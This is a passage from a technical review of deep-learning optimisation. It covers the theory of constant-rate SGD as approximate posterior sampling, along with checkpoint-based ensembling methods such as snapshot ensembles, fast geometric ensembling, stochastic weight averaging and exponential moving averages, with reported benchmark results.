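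With many weights, one learning rate has to serve every direction. Mandt and colleagues chose the rate that minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. For two Gaussians with the same centre it is

½ [N Tr(AΣ) − log|Σ| − log|NA| − D]

where D is the number of weights and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Taking the trace of the equation for Σ gives Tr(AΣ) = (ε/2S) Tr(C). Since Σ is proportional to ε/S, log|Σ| is D log(ε/S) plus a constant. That leaves

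(Nε/4S) Tr(C) − (D/2) log(ε/S)

to minimise, and setting the derivative with respect to ε/S to zero gives

ε* = 2SD / (N Tr(C))

This is the formula for one weight, with the average noise variance Tr(C)/D in place of c.

Even with the best single learning rate, the iterates can match the posterior badly. If the model is correctly specified, C equals A, and the equation for Σ gives (ε/2S) times the identity matrix. The iterates then spread equally in all directions, while the posterior is much wider in flat directions than in steep ones. With curvatures of 1 and 0.01, ε* is about 0.0101 for the same N and S. At that rate the iterates have twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and 2% of it in the flat one. The Polyak-Ruppert average, by contrast, has the same covariance as the posterior when C equals A.

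Preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix H instead of a single learning rate, fixes the shape. The equation for the covariance becomes

HAΣ + ΣAH = (1/S) HCH

Setting H = (2S/N) C⁻¹ makes the right-hand side (2/N)H, and the left-hand side has the same value when Σ = A⁻¹/N. The stationary distribution is therefore exactly the posterior, if the four assumptions hold. Intuitively, C⁻¹ shortens the steps in noisy directions, so that no direction receives more than its share of noise relative to the pull towards the centre.

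The size of a full matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so Mandt and colleagues also derived a diagonal version that gives each weight its own rate. The inverse C⁻¹ exists only if the gradient has some noise in every direction. It doesn't exist for the two-weight model, whose second weight never receives a gradient from the data. Mandt and colleagues suggest adding a little artificial noise in such cases.

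They tested the theory on linear regression, using data on wine ratings (4,898 examples) and protein structure (45,730), and on logistic regression, using data on skin detection in images (245,057). They compared constant-rate training with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds artificial noise to each step and approaches the exact posterior as the learning rate shrinks to zero. The table gives the KL divergence from the posterior, where lower is better.

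| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best single rate | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

The measured covariance of the iterates agreed closely with the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck prediction, so the theory described SGD well on these problems. But only the full preconditioner brought the iterates close to the posterior on all three datasets, and it is impractical for large networks. These models also have at most 11 input features, and their loss functions have a single minimum.

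### Averages as samples

Averaging offers another way to correct the shape. Mandt and colleagues proposed cutting a long run into windows of T steps, averaging the iterates within each window and treating each average as one sample. This needs a fifth assumption: that the model is correctly specified and N is large, so that C = A. In a direction with curvature a, the variance of a window's average is

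(1/(STa)) × [1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ)/x], with x = εTa

If the window is one pass through the data, ST equals N and the first factor is the posterior variance. The factor in brackets is close to 1 when x is large, which means that one pass is many times longer than the time over which the search's positions stay correlated.

The next table is for 50,000 examples and batches of 128. Each entry is a variance divided by the posterior variance in the same direction, so a perfect sampler would score 1 in both columns.

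| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One iterate, ε = 0.0101 | 1.98 | 0.020 |
| One iterate, ε = 0.05 | 9.8 | 0.098 |
| Average of one pass, ε = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.092 |
| Average of 100 passes, ε = 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0095 |

In the steep direction, the one-pass averages vary almost as much as the posterior. Averaging all 100 passes gives a single point very near the minimum, which is a better estimate of the best weights but carries no information about the width of the posterior. SWA averages the whole trajectory, whereas a sampler has to keep the one-pass averages separate and run the network once for each.

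The flat direction remains a problem. The learning rate must be high enough that the position along this direction after one pass barely depends on the position before it, but below 2 divided by the largest curvature, or training diverges. To get within 5% of the posterior variance, x has to be about 20. With 391 steps per pass, this limits the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest to about 39. The practical limit is lower, because the continuous-time assumption fails at learning rates too low to make training diverge. For higher ratios, Mandt and colleagues suggest preconditioning with an approximation to A⁻¹.

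They also argue that, under the five assumptions, no method relying only on noisy gradients can do much better than one sample per pass. If a method could draw independent posterior samples with less computation, the mean of many samples would locate the minimum more efficiently than Polyak-Ruppert averaging. That would contradict the proof that Polyak-Ruppert averaging is optimal. The argument doesn't cover methods that also use knowledge of where the noise comes from.

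Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, proved that the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck approximation holds as the dataset grows, without requiring a convex loss or batches large enough to make the noise Gaussian. But they called the claim that each pass through the data yields one true posterior sample "erroneous", because the terms that Mandt and colleagues had neglected are not small after a single pass.

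The formula for the window average shows how large those terms can be. At the learning rate that gives single iterates the correct variance in some direction, x is exactly 2 for a one-pass window and the factor in brackets is 0.57, so the average has only 57% of the posterior variance in that direction. A much higher rate would fix this if the curvatures allowed it, so the original claim is better read as a limit that favourable problems can approach. In a simulation by Negrea and colleagues, the covariance was close to the predicted long-run value for averages over eight passes, but not for averages over one. An eight-pass average varies far less than the posterior, so its deviation from the centre would have to be scaled up before it could serve as a sample.

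Saving single iterates can be even slower. In a logistic regression on a million records of airline delays, Negrea and colleagues found that SGD needed about 150 passes over the data for each roughly independent sample without preconditioning, and about one with a suitable preconditioner. They also showed that preconditioning with A⁻¹ instead of C⁻¹ gives iterates with covariance A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N, which may be the better target for a misspecified model.

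### Testing the assumptions in deep networks

The proof by Negrea and colleagues assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, and its stationary distribution requires positive curvature. Neither condition fits a network with more weights than training examples well. In appendices to their 2019 paper, Maddox and colleagues tested two of the four assumptions, constant noise and a quadratic loss with positive curvature, on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

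Maddox and colleagues first estimated Tr(C) and used it to calculate ε*, which was about 4 for networks that people train at about 0.1. The usual rate therefore appears far too low for the posterior, although it was too high in the one-weight example above. This is because the formula uses the average noise per weight. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, a rate of 4 corresponds to an average noise variance of 0.00128. Maddox and colleagues suggest that over-parameterisation leaves many directions with no gradient noise, which lowers the average, and that D should perhaps count only the effective parameters. The result is not evidence that ordinary training produces too narrow a posterior, because it assumes positive curvature, which the same appendices found to be false.

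The assumption about curvature failed most clearly. At the end of training, the Hessian of a 164-layer network had eigenvalues ranging from −272 to 3,580. In a direction with negative curvature, the gradient pushes the weights away from the supposed centre, so the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process has no stationary distribution there. Other work cited by Maddox and colleagues found directions along which the loss is completely flat. The gradient is zero along these directions, so the weights drift, or stay where they started if the noise is also zero.

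The assumption of constant noise did somewhat better. Tr(C) changed considerably over a full training run but was almost constant during a late phase with a constant learning rate. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak support, because a matrix can change while its trace stays the same. They advised choosing the learning rate by the likelihood of held-out data, which amounts to tuning the width of the distribution for good predictions.

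The theory also assumes that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. Ordinary training violates this assumption because it shuffles the data and uses every example once per pass. If the weights barely move during a pass, the gradient errors must sum to zero by the end of it, so a positive error at one step makes negative errors later in the pass more likely. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the effect for a quadratic loss whose noise is proportional to its curvature. In steep directions, the influence of each step's noise on the weights fades in much less than one pass, so the usual result holds. In flat directions, the noise from a whole pass accumulates and mostly cancels.

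The variance of the iterates in flat directions is then proportional to the curvature, whereas the posterior variance is inversely proportional to it. Kühn and Rosenow examined the 5,000 directions of highest curvature in LeNet, a small image network, and found that this effect reduced the fluctuations in the loss by 62% compared with a model that assumes equal variance in every direction.

Shuffling also undermines the one-pass sampler, which works only if each batch is a fresh random draw from the whole dataset. The proof of the Polyak-Ruppert theorem splits the error of an average into a term for the two ends of the averaging window and a term for the mean of the noise. If each window is exactly one shuffled pass and the noise doesn't depend on the weights, the second term is zero. In the steep direction in the table above, the variance of a one-pass average would then fall from 95% of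 the posterior's to about 5%.

### The posterior reading since 2025

Researchers still use the 2017 result. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites it as the background for SWAG. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD as sampling from a tempered posterior proportional to exp(−loss/T), where T is the temperature. It lists the conditions as small steps, small batches, noise that varies slowly with the weights, and some noise in every direction. The ordinary posterior has T = 1/N. With unit noise in every direction, the theory of Mandt and colleagues gives T = ε/(2S), so the temperature is proportional to the learning rate at a fixed S. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) likewise describes constant-rate training as a trade-off between low loss and widely spread weights, with a temperature that rises with the learning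 rate.

Changing the temperature rescales the whole loss, so it can't correct a distribution that is too wide in some directions and too narrow in others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that the noise in real networks differs by direction and position, and that SGD can get stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not.

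Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to fix the theory by dropping the assumption that the loss is quadratic. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the shape of the low-loss region limits where the weights can go. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of the number of steps, which is an exponent of 0.5. For a ResNet18 image classifier at a low learning rate, they measured an exponent of 0.004, so a run 1,000 times as long would move the weights only about 3% further. Three small language models that continued training on their original data had exponents between 0.32 and 0.49.

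In their model, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on how easily the weights can move through that region. They tested this by training many small networks on a two-dimensional toy dataset and grouping the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the approximate posterior did. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions nearly agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

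This supports a local connection between SGD and the posterior, but a user would have to know the correction before treating checkpoints as samples. The correction contains a length scale, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose by comparing their predictions with observed SGD solutions. The theory assumes that training reaches a steady state, and it doesn't fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Hennick and De Baerdemacker obtained their reference posterior from SGLD, and *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that existing guarantees that SGLD samples the whole posterior rest on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks.

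## Keeping several checkpoints and averaging their predictions (2017 to 2018)

In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed three ways to build an ensemble from one training run without requiring its checkpoints to be posterior samples. All three average the predicted probabilities of checkpoints chosen to be accurate but make different mistakes. Neighbouring checkpoints late in a run, however, make nearly the same mistakes. When Loshchilov and Hutter trained an image classifier for 150 epochs (passes through the training data), for example, averaging the predictions from epochs 148, 149 and 150 was no better than using epoch 150 alone. All three methods therefore use the learning rate to move the checkpoints apart.

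### Snapshot ensembles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, made the network converge several times during one run:

1. Divide the training steps into M cycles of equal length.
2. Start each cycle at a high learning rate α₀ and lower it almost to zero.
3. Save the weights at the end of the cycle.
4. Raise the rate abruptly to α₀ and continue from the same weights.
5. At prediction time, average the probabilities from the last few snapshots.

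In a cycle of L steps, the learning rate after s steps is

α = (α₀/2) × (1 + cos(πs/L))

The high rate is meant to push the weights out of the region where they have settled, and the falling rate is meant to let them converge again. The schedule comes from *SGDR* by Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), who used it to get a good single network sooner.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of using the same 300 epochs to train a 100-layer image classifier. The table gives test error in percent on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with ten classes.

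| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, standard schedule | 3.74 | 19.25 |
| Six evenly spaced checkpoints, standard schedule | 3.80 | 19.30 |
| Six networks from new random starts, 50 epochs each | 4.52 | 18.38 |
| Six snapshots, α₀ = 0.2 | 3.44 | 17.41 |

Without the cycles, keeping six checkpoints did not help. Restarting from new random weights helped on CIFAR-100, but 50 epochs per start were too few to train such a large network well. In tests with a smaller network, new starts eventually became more accurate than snapshots as the training budget grew. A snapshot ensemble was about as accurate as an ensemble of two independent networks that were each trained for the full 300 epochs. On ImageNet, two cycles reduced the error from 24.01% to 23.33%, but three reduced it only to 23.96%, perhaps because the cycles were too short.

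Loshchilov and Hutter later reproduced the gain with another network. Averaging the predictions of snapshots from epochs 30, 70 and 150 lowered its CIFAR-100 error from 19.57% to 17.75%, about as much as averaging the predictions of the final networks from three separate runs.

Whether each restart finds a new minimum is less clear. Huang and colleagues mixed the weights of the final snapshot with those of each earlier one in varying proportions. For most pairs, the test error rose sharply in between, which suggests separate minima. The last checkpoints of a standard run showed no such rise. In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018), Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues also found that restarts carried the weights across a barrier in the training loss. But on a two-dimensional slice of the loss surface, the snapshots were not at local minima and did not appear to lie in different basins.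 They concluded that it might be an "oversimplification" to say that restarts escape local minima. The validation loss on that slice was lower between the two snapshots than at either of them. The results may differ because Gotmare and colleagues restarted at a learning rate of 0.05, a quarter of the rate Huang and colleagues used, although the networks also differed.

Gillis and Trappenberg write that snapshots typically stay in one basin. If a basin is a region where the loss stays low along straight lines between good solutions, this claim is too general, because the loss rises along the lines between most of the snapshots in the 2017 experiment. Whether snapshots stay in one basin probably depends on how high the learning rate is at each restart.

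Cyclical schedules remain in use. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) describes a run with three cycles of 400 epochs. It saves a checkpoint after each of the last ten epochs of every cycle and averages the predictions of five of these 30 checkpoints.

### The best checkpoints of an ordinary run

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Checkpoint Ensembles*, left the training schedule alone and chose the members by their validation scores, which measure performance on held-out data:

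1. Train as usual and save the weights after every epoch. Stop when the validation score has not improved for ten epochs.
2. Rank the checkpoints by validation score.
3. Keep the best k, where k is 15 or the number of the best epoch, whichever is smaller.
4. Average their predicted probabilities with equal weight.

They expected moderately high learning rates to work best, because the weights would then circle one optimum or cross several, and each checkpoint might be confident about different inputs. To test this, they repeated the experiments over a wide range of learning rates.

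The first dataset was 11,228 Reuters newswires in 46 topics, classified by a network with one hidden layer. The researchers tried 41 learning rates from 10⁻³·⁵ to 10⁻¹·⁵ and trained five models at each, 205 in total. The second dataset was CIFAR-10, classified by a small convolutional network. They trained 185 models on it, using 37 learning rates from 10⁻⁴·³ to 10⁻²·⁵. The baseline was the single checkpoint with the best validation score. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change in accuracy, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

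| | Reuters | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the best k checkpoints | 0.0105 to 0.0140 | 0.0186 to 0.0225 |
| Predictions of five independent runs | 0.0150 to 0.0255 | 0.0373 to 0.0477 |
| Weights of the best k checkpoints | 0.0017 to 0.0048 | −0.0180 to −0.0075 |
| Weights of the best checkpoint and the four before it | −0.0048 to −0.0016 | −0.0117 to −0.0079 |

Based on the midpoints of these intervals, the checkpoint ensemble achieved about 60% of the gain from independent runs on Reuters and 48% on CIFAR-10. These figures are averages over the whole sweep, including rates that nobody would use in practice, so they don't show the gain for a well-tuned network.

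At each method's best learning rate on CIFAR-10, the checkpoint ensemble needed about 50 epochs, the single checkpoint 70 and the five independent runs 280 in total. On Reuters, they needed about two, five and twelve epochs respectively. These counts stop at the best validation score, so they omit the ten further epochs that the stopping rule requires, an omission that matters most on Reuters. Under the selection rule, a run whose best epoch is the second supplies only two members. The best learning rate for the checkpoint ensemble was close to the best one for independent runs, so Chen and colleagues suggested using checkpoint ensembles to tune larger ensembles with less computation.

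The third dataset contained records of 57,000 surgeries, from which a recurrent network predicted low blood oxygen (about 8 million labelled time points) and low exhaled carbon dioxide (about 3 million). Both complications are rare, so the researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model finds positive cases without raising false alarms. They tried five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01.

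For low oxygen, the largest gain over the single best checkpoint was 0.0062, from 0.2261 to 0.2323. For low carbon dioxide, it was 0.0127, from 0.4059 to 0.4186. Neither task gained at the highest rate, because the first epoch was the best and the ensemble had only one member. The gains at the other rates were several times their standard deviations, but those standard deviations came from resampling the test data for one trained model per rate, so they leave out variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues did not report independent runs or weight averages for this dataset.

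### Short cycles along low-loss paths

Snapshot ensembles rely on long cycles to move the weights far apart. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) that much shorter moves could be enough.

They started with two networks trained from different random starts. On the straight line between two such networks, the test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, no better than guessing. But a path with a single bend could connect the same two networks with almost no rise in error. To find it, they placed the bend θ at the midpoint of the line and adjusted it to minimise the average loss along the path:

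∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt

Here φ(t) is the point a fraction t of the way along the path. Each training step picks a random t, computes the gradient of the loss at that point and uses it to update θ, while the endpoints stay fixed. The highest test error on the resulting path was 7.28%, compared with about 7% at the ends. Simple curves of low loss can therefore join good solutions that look isolated along straight lines, a property called mode connectivity. Draxler and colleagues discovered it independently in the same year. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues found that many independent solutions lie on connected multi-dimensional surfaces of low loss, and built ensembles from models on those surfaces.

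Garipov and colleagues then paired the network at one end of a path with a second network on the path and averaged the two networks' predictions. The pair's error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along. From 40% onwards, the pair was as accurate as an ensemble of the two endpoints. Networks on the path therefore differ enough to improve an ensemble well before the path reaches another independently trained network.

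Their practical method, fast geometric ensembling (FGE), never computes a path:

1. Train normally for about 80% of the usual budget.
2. Switch to short cycles of two to four epochs in which the learning rate falls and rises linearly, for example between 0.05 and 0.0005.
3. Save the weights whenever the rate reaches its lowest point.
4. Average the predictions of the saved networks.

The high learning rate moves the weights away from the last checkpoint and raises the error, which falls again at the low rate. For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, successive FGE checkpoints were about 7 units apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for snapshots. The next table gives that network's test error in percent for each method, using the training compute of one, two or three ordinary runs.

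| | CIFAR-100, one run | Two | Three | CIFAR-10, one run | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | 21.5 | 19.04 | 18.59 | 4.72 | 4.10 | 3.77 |
| Snapshot ensembles | 20.9 | 19.28 | 18.91 | 4.66 | 4.37 | 4.30 |
| FGE | 20.2 | 18.67 | 18.21 | 4.54 | 4.21 | 3.98 |

FGE beat snapshots throughout, but on CIFAR-10 independent networks were better once there was enough compute to train two. The comparison also favours FGE in one respect, because each of its runs supplied six networks. With three runs, it averaged 18 networks against three independent ones, so it needed six times the compute at prediction time. Networks from the same FGE run were less varied than independent ones, with two giving different labels to 14.57% of the test images, compared with 19.97% for two independent networks.

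### Why averaging the weights hurt on CIFAR-10

Garipov and colleagues also noticed that points on the line between successive FGE checkpoints in weight space had lower error than the checkpoints. This led to stochastic weight averaging (SWA), a version of FGE that produces a single model. Yet Chen and colleagues had lost accuracy when they averaged weights from a single run on the same dataset.

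They did not investigate the cause. They cited two general objections that Joachim Utans raised in 1996. The networks may be in different minima, or they may have the same solution with their hidden units in a different order. They thought using a single run might reduce both problems. Reordering seems unlikely within one run. Outdated batch normalisation statistics cannot be the cause, because the network had no batch normalisation.

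More likely, the checkpoints did not surround a good central point, though this is an inference. Izmailov and colleagues showed that the gap between averaging weights and averaging predictions grows with the square of the checkpoints' distance from their mean. Spacing in epochs is a poor guide to this distance, since FGE checkpoints are two to four epochs apart and still average well. But FGE starts from a mostly trained network, whose weights then move around within a good region. If the weights are still moving in one direction, their mean lags behind the latest checkpoint.

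The learning rate could cause either problem. At a high rate the checkpoints may be too far apart, and at a low rate they may still be approaching the minimum. The CIFAR-10 sweep covered a 63-fold range of learning rates, and the reported interval combines the results from all the rates, so we can't tell from it which ones made the results worse.

Selecting checkpoints by validation score may have made weight averaging worse. The score measures each checkpoint separately, so the selected checkpoints can come from different parts of the run, and the weights between them may perform poorly. Averaging predictions doesn't use those intermediate weights. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because averaging five consecutive checkpoints also hurt. Those five were the best checkpoint and the four before it, so if the network was still improving, the earlier ones would pull the average toward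 worse weights. This could also explain why averaging consecutive checkpoints hurt on Reuters, while averaging the best k, which can include later checkpoints, helped slightly.

The CIFAR-10 result does not carry over to large language models. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) combined up to 20 neighbouring checkpoints of models with as many as 13 billion weights. Averaging the weights tended to raise benchmark scores more than a majority vote among the same checkpoints. A vote discards the checkpoints' probabilities, so this is not quite the comparison that Chen and colleagues made.

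### Disagreement without posterior weights

Unlike a single averaged network, these ensembles have members whose predictions can differ. But the members share a starting point and much of their training, so they may make the same prediction even where the training data doesn't determine it, as late checkpoints of the two-weight model do on (1, 1).

Some of the disagreement may also come from unfinished training, since an earlier checkpoint may not yet have learned something that the data do determine. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that snapshots are diverse but inaccurate early in training and become accurate but more correlated later.

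The equal weights have no Bayesian justification either. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, describe each ensembling method as an average over its own distribution of weights. For a checkpoint ensemble, this distribution gives each of the k members a probability of 1/k, regardless of its posterior density. That density is proportional to exp(−N × loss), so with 50,000 training examples, a member whose loss is 0.001 nats lower than another's has a density e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as high.

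Weighting the members by posterior density would not fix this, because nearly all the weight would go to one checkpoint. The Bayesian model average weights each region of parameter space by its probability, which depends on the region's width as well as its density. A single snapshot contains no information about that width. Huang and colleagues save each snapshot when the learning rate is almost zero, and according to the theory of Mandt and colleagues, the iterates then have almost no spread.

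*Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) adapted the same cosine cycle to sample from the posterior. The method runs ordinary SGD while the learning rate is high to find a new region. It then adds random noise scaled to the posterior once the rate is low, and collects several samples from that region. It also includes a scheme for weighting samples from different cycles. The convergence proof leaves out the high-rate stage, so it does not guarantee that a practical run visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

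The three checkpoint methods of 2017 and 2018 add no such noise, and their developers judged the ensembles by error rates or precision-recall curves. Those results show that the ensembles predicted better, but not whether their members disagree on the inputs where the ensemble is likely to be wrong.

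## Folding the checkpoints into one network (2018)

Building on fast geometric ensembling, Izmailov and colleagues developed stochastic weight averaging (SWA) in 2018. The ensemble's checkpoints lay around the edge of a region of accurate networks, and averaging their weights produced a single, more accurate network nearer the middle.

### The algorithm

SWA changes only the last part of a training run:

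1. Train normally for about 75% of the usual number of epochs, then copy the weights into a running mean w̄.
2. Continue SGD from the same weights at a constant or cyclical learning rate.
3. Add the current weights w to the running mean at the end of each cycle, or after each epoch if the rate is constant.
4. At the end, run the training data through the averaged network once to compute its batch normalisation statistics.

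If the mean already contains n sets of weights, the update in step 3 is

w̄ ← (n × w̄ + w) / (n + 1)

The average never feeds back into training, because SGD always continues from w. In a cycle of c steps, the learning rate at step i is

α = (1 − i/c) × α₁ + (i/c) × α₂

so it falls in a straight line to α₂ and then jumps back up towards α₁. Fast geometric ensembling raises the rate gradually, but Izmailov and colleagues preferred the jump because exploring the region mattered more to them than the accuracy of each checkpoint. A constant rate explores faster still, and its checkpoints are worse. They used constant rates of 0.01 or 0.05 for most of their networks on CIFAR, and found that a rate between the highest and lowest of the normal schedule usually worked best.

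SWA uses the same arithmetic as Polyak-Ruppert averaging, but in a different setting. The classical theorem assumes shrinking steps and a strongly convex loss, and gives the rate at which the average approaches the minimum. SWA keeps the learning rate high so that the checkpoints stay spread out, and no theorem guarantees where their average will end up when the loss is not convex. SWA also usually averages one set of weights per epoch instead of every iterate. When Maddox and colleagues applied SWA to language models in 2019, however, they averaged after every batch because it worked much better.

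### Why one network can imitate many

Let f(w) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to some class on a fixed input. Write w̄ for the mean of n checkpoints and Δᵢ for wᵢ − w̄, the deviation of checkpoint i from the mean. If the checkpoints are close together, each prediction can be expanded around w̄:

f(wᵢ) = f(w̄) + ∇f·Δᵢ + ½ ΔᵢᵀHΔᵢ + …

Here ∇f and H hold the first and second derivatives of the prediction at w̄. The deviations sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel when we average the predictions:

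(1/n) Σ f(wᵢ) = f(w̄) + (1/2n) Σ ΔᵢᵀHΔᵢ + …

The left side is the ensemble's prediction and f(w̄) is that of the averaged network. The gap between them is of second order in the distance between the checkpoints. But the difference between two members is of first order:

f(wᵢ) − f(wⱼ) = ∇f·(Δᵢ − Δⱼ) + …

If the checkpoints move ten times closer together, the differences between members shrink about 10-fold and the gap between the ensemble and the averaged network shrinks about 100-fold. The two-weight model shows this on the input (1, 1). Both members have a first weight of 2 and their second weights are equal and opposite, so the averaged network always gives 0.881.

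| Second weights | Members' probabilities | Difference between members | Gap between ensemble and averaged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0.993 and 0.269 | 0.724 | 0.250 |
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.909 and 0.846 | 0.063 | 0.0036 |
| 0.03 and −0.03 | 0.884 and 0.878 | 0.0063 | 0.00004 |

To first order, the terms that cancel are the members' disagreement. For a yes-or-no question and small differences, the disagreement term in the entropy split is approximately the variance of the members' probabilities divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is their mean. To first order, that variance is the average of the squares of the terms that cancel. The averaged network can therefore match the ensemble's mean prediction almost perfectly and still give nearly the same output whether every checkpoint gives 0.88 or they range from 0.85 to 0.91.

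Izmailov and colleagues checked the approximation by running fast geometric ensembling for 20 epochs with a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. The averaged network and the ensemble chose the same label for 95.26% of the test images, while consecutive members of the ensemble agreed on at most 87.33%. The averaged network matched the ensemble's class probabilities less closely than its labels. The average distance between their lists of probabilities was 0.079, compared with 0.126 for consecutive members.

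The second figure means the averaged network was only slightly closer to the ensemble than a typical member would be. If the members' predictions scattered independently around the ensemble's, a typical member would be about 0.126/√2, or 0.09, away from it. The second-order terms are therefore probably too large to ignore in a real network, even for checkpoints a few epochs apart. The averaged network and the ensemble could still agree on most labels if they differed mainly in confidence.

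The averaged network sometimes has a lower NLL than an ensemble of its checkpoints. Maddox and colleagues compared SWA with an ensemble of the checkpoints from the same SWA run on CIFAR-100. The ensemble had the lower NLL for VGG-16, an older convolutional network (0.898 against 1.278), but SWA had the lower NLL for the 164-layer residual network (0.737 against 0.784).

### Gains in accuracy

The table gives test accuracy in percent. A network's budget is the number of epochs after which ordinary training stops improving it. The figures for SWA and ordinary training are means of three runs, and each fast geometric ensemble contains 6 to 12 networks.

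| | Ordinary training | SWA, one budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets | Fast geometric ensemble, one budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 | 74.26 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 | 79.84 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 | 82.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 95.28 | 95.56 | 95.83 | 95.45 |

On CIFAR-100, SWA captured between 44% and 95% of the ensemble's gain within one budget, and it needed only one network at prediction time.

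On ImageNet, the researchers started from fully trained public models and ran SWA for ten more epochs. Accuracy rose from 76.15% to 76.97% for ResNet-50, from 78.31% to 78.94% for ResNet-152, and from 77.65% to 78.44% for DenseNet-161. These comparisons are weaker than those on CIFAR because the baseline is the starting model, not one given ten more epochs of ordinary training.

Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 from random weights for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, and averaged the weights from epoch 140 onwards. The individual checkpoints were about 65% accurate, but the averaged network reached 81.7%, slightly more than the 80.82% from ordinary training over 200 epochs. So the individual checkpoints don't need to be good networks, although the researchers still recommended starting from a mostly trained network because it was faster and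 more stable.

### Exponential moving averages

Some practitioners already averaged weights with an exponential moving average (EMA), which gives older iterates exponentially less weight:

w̄ ← αw̄ + (1 − α)w

An exponential moving average (EMA) gives an iterate that is j updates old a weight of (1 − α)αʲ. With α = 0.998, the average covers roughly the last 500 updates. Izmailov and colleagues reported that an EMA did about as well as ordinary training, which might suggest that SWA's advantage comes from weighting the checkpoints equally.

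The learning rate is a better explanation. People usually combined the EMA with a learning rate that falls almost to zero, where the weights stop moving and their average is the same as the last iterate. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, kept five EMAs with different values of α alongside each training run and chose the stopping epoch on held-out data. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the best EMA peaked while the learning rate was still fairly high, and fell as the rate declined further. In all their experiments with this schedule, the best stopping epoch came less than three quarters of the way through training.

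The EMA was as good as SWA when stopped at that point. It scored 78.55% on that network, compared with 78.69% for SWA and 77.63% for ordinary training. On a wide residual network, the EMA scored 82.72%, SWA 82.71% and ordinary training 81.07%. The EMA and SWA were within 0.4 percentage points of each other on all five combinations of network and dataset.

Batch normalisation limits how long an EMA's memory can be. The EMAs with the longest memory failed when they used a running average of the batch statistics, but recovered fully when Morales-Brotons and colleagues recomputed those statistics from the data. Recomputing them continually takes a lot of computation, which matters for methods that use the EMA as a "teacher", a second network whose predictions serve as training targets for the first. The EMA is a useful teacher partly because it becomes accurate early in training. Copying its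 weights back into the network being trained did not help, because the noise in the next SGD steps soon undid the improvement.

### Less noise or a flatter solution

In the fixed-rate run, SWA's average was more than 16 percentage points better than the checkpoints it averaged and about one point better than ordinary training. The two gains need separate explanations because ordinary training also ends with little noise, since its learning rate falls.

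Noise reduction is enough to explain the larger gain. Suppose that the iterates scatter around a centre with standard deviation σ in each of d independent directions. When d is large, almost every iterate is about σ√d from the centre, but the mean of k independent iterates is only about σ√(d/k) away. Izmailov and colleagues described this geometry themselves, and *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) still presents SWA as an estimator of a solution that batch noise keeps the training run from reaching.

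Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, made the account more precise. If gᵢ is the gradient at step i and λ is a constant learning rate, the weights after i steps are w₀ − λ(g₁ + … + gᵢ). The first gradient appears in all k iterates and the last in only one, so the mean of the iterates is

w₀ − Σ λ × (k + 1 − i)/k × gᵢ

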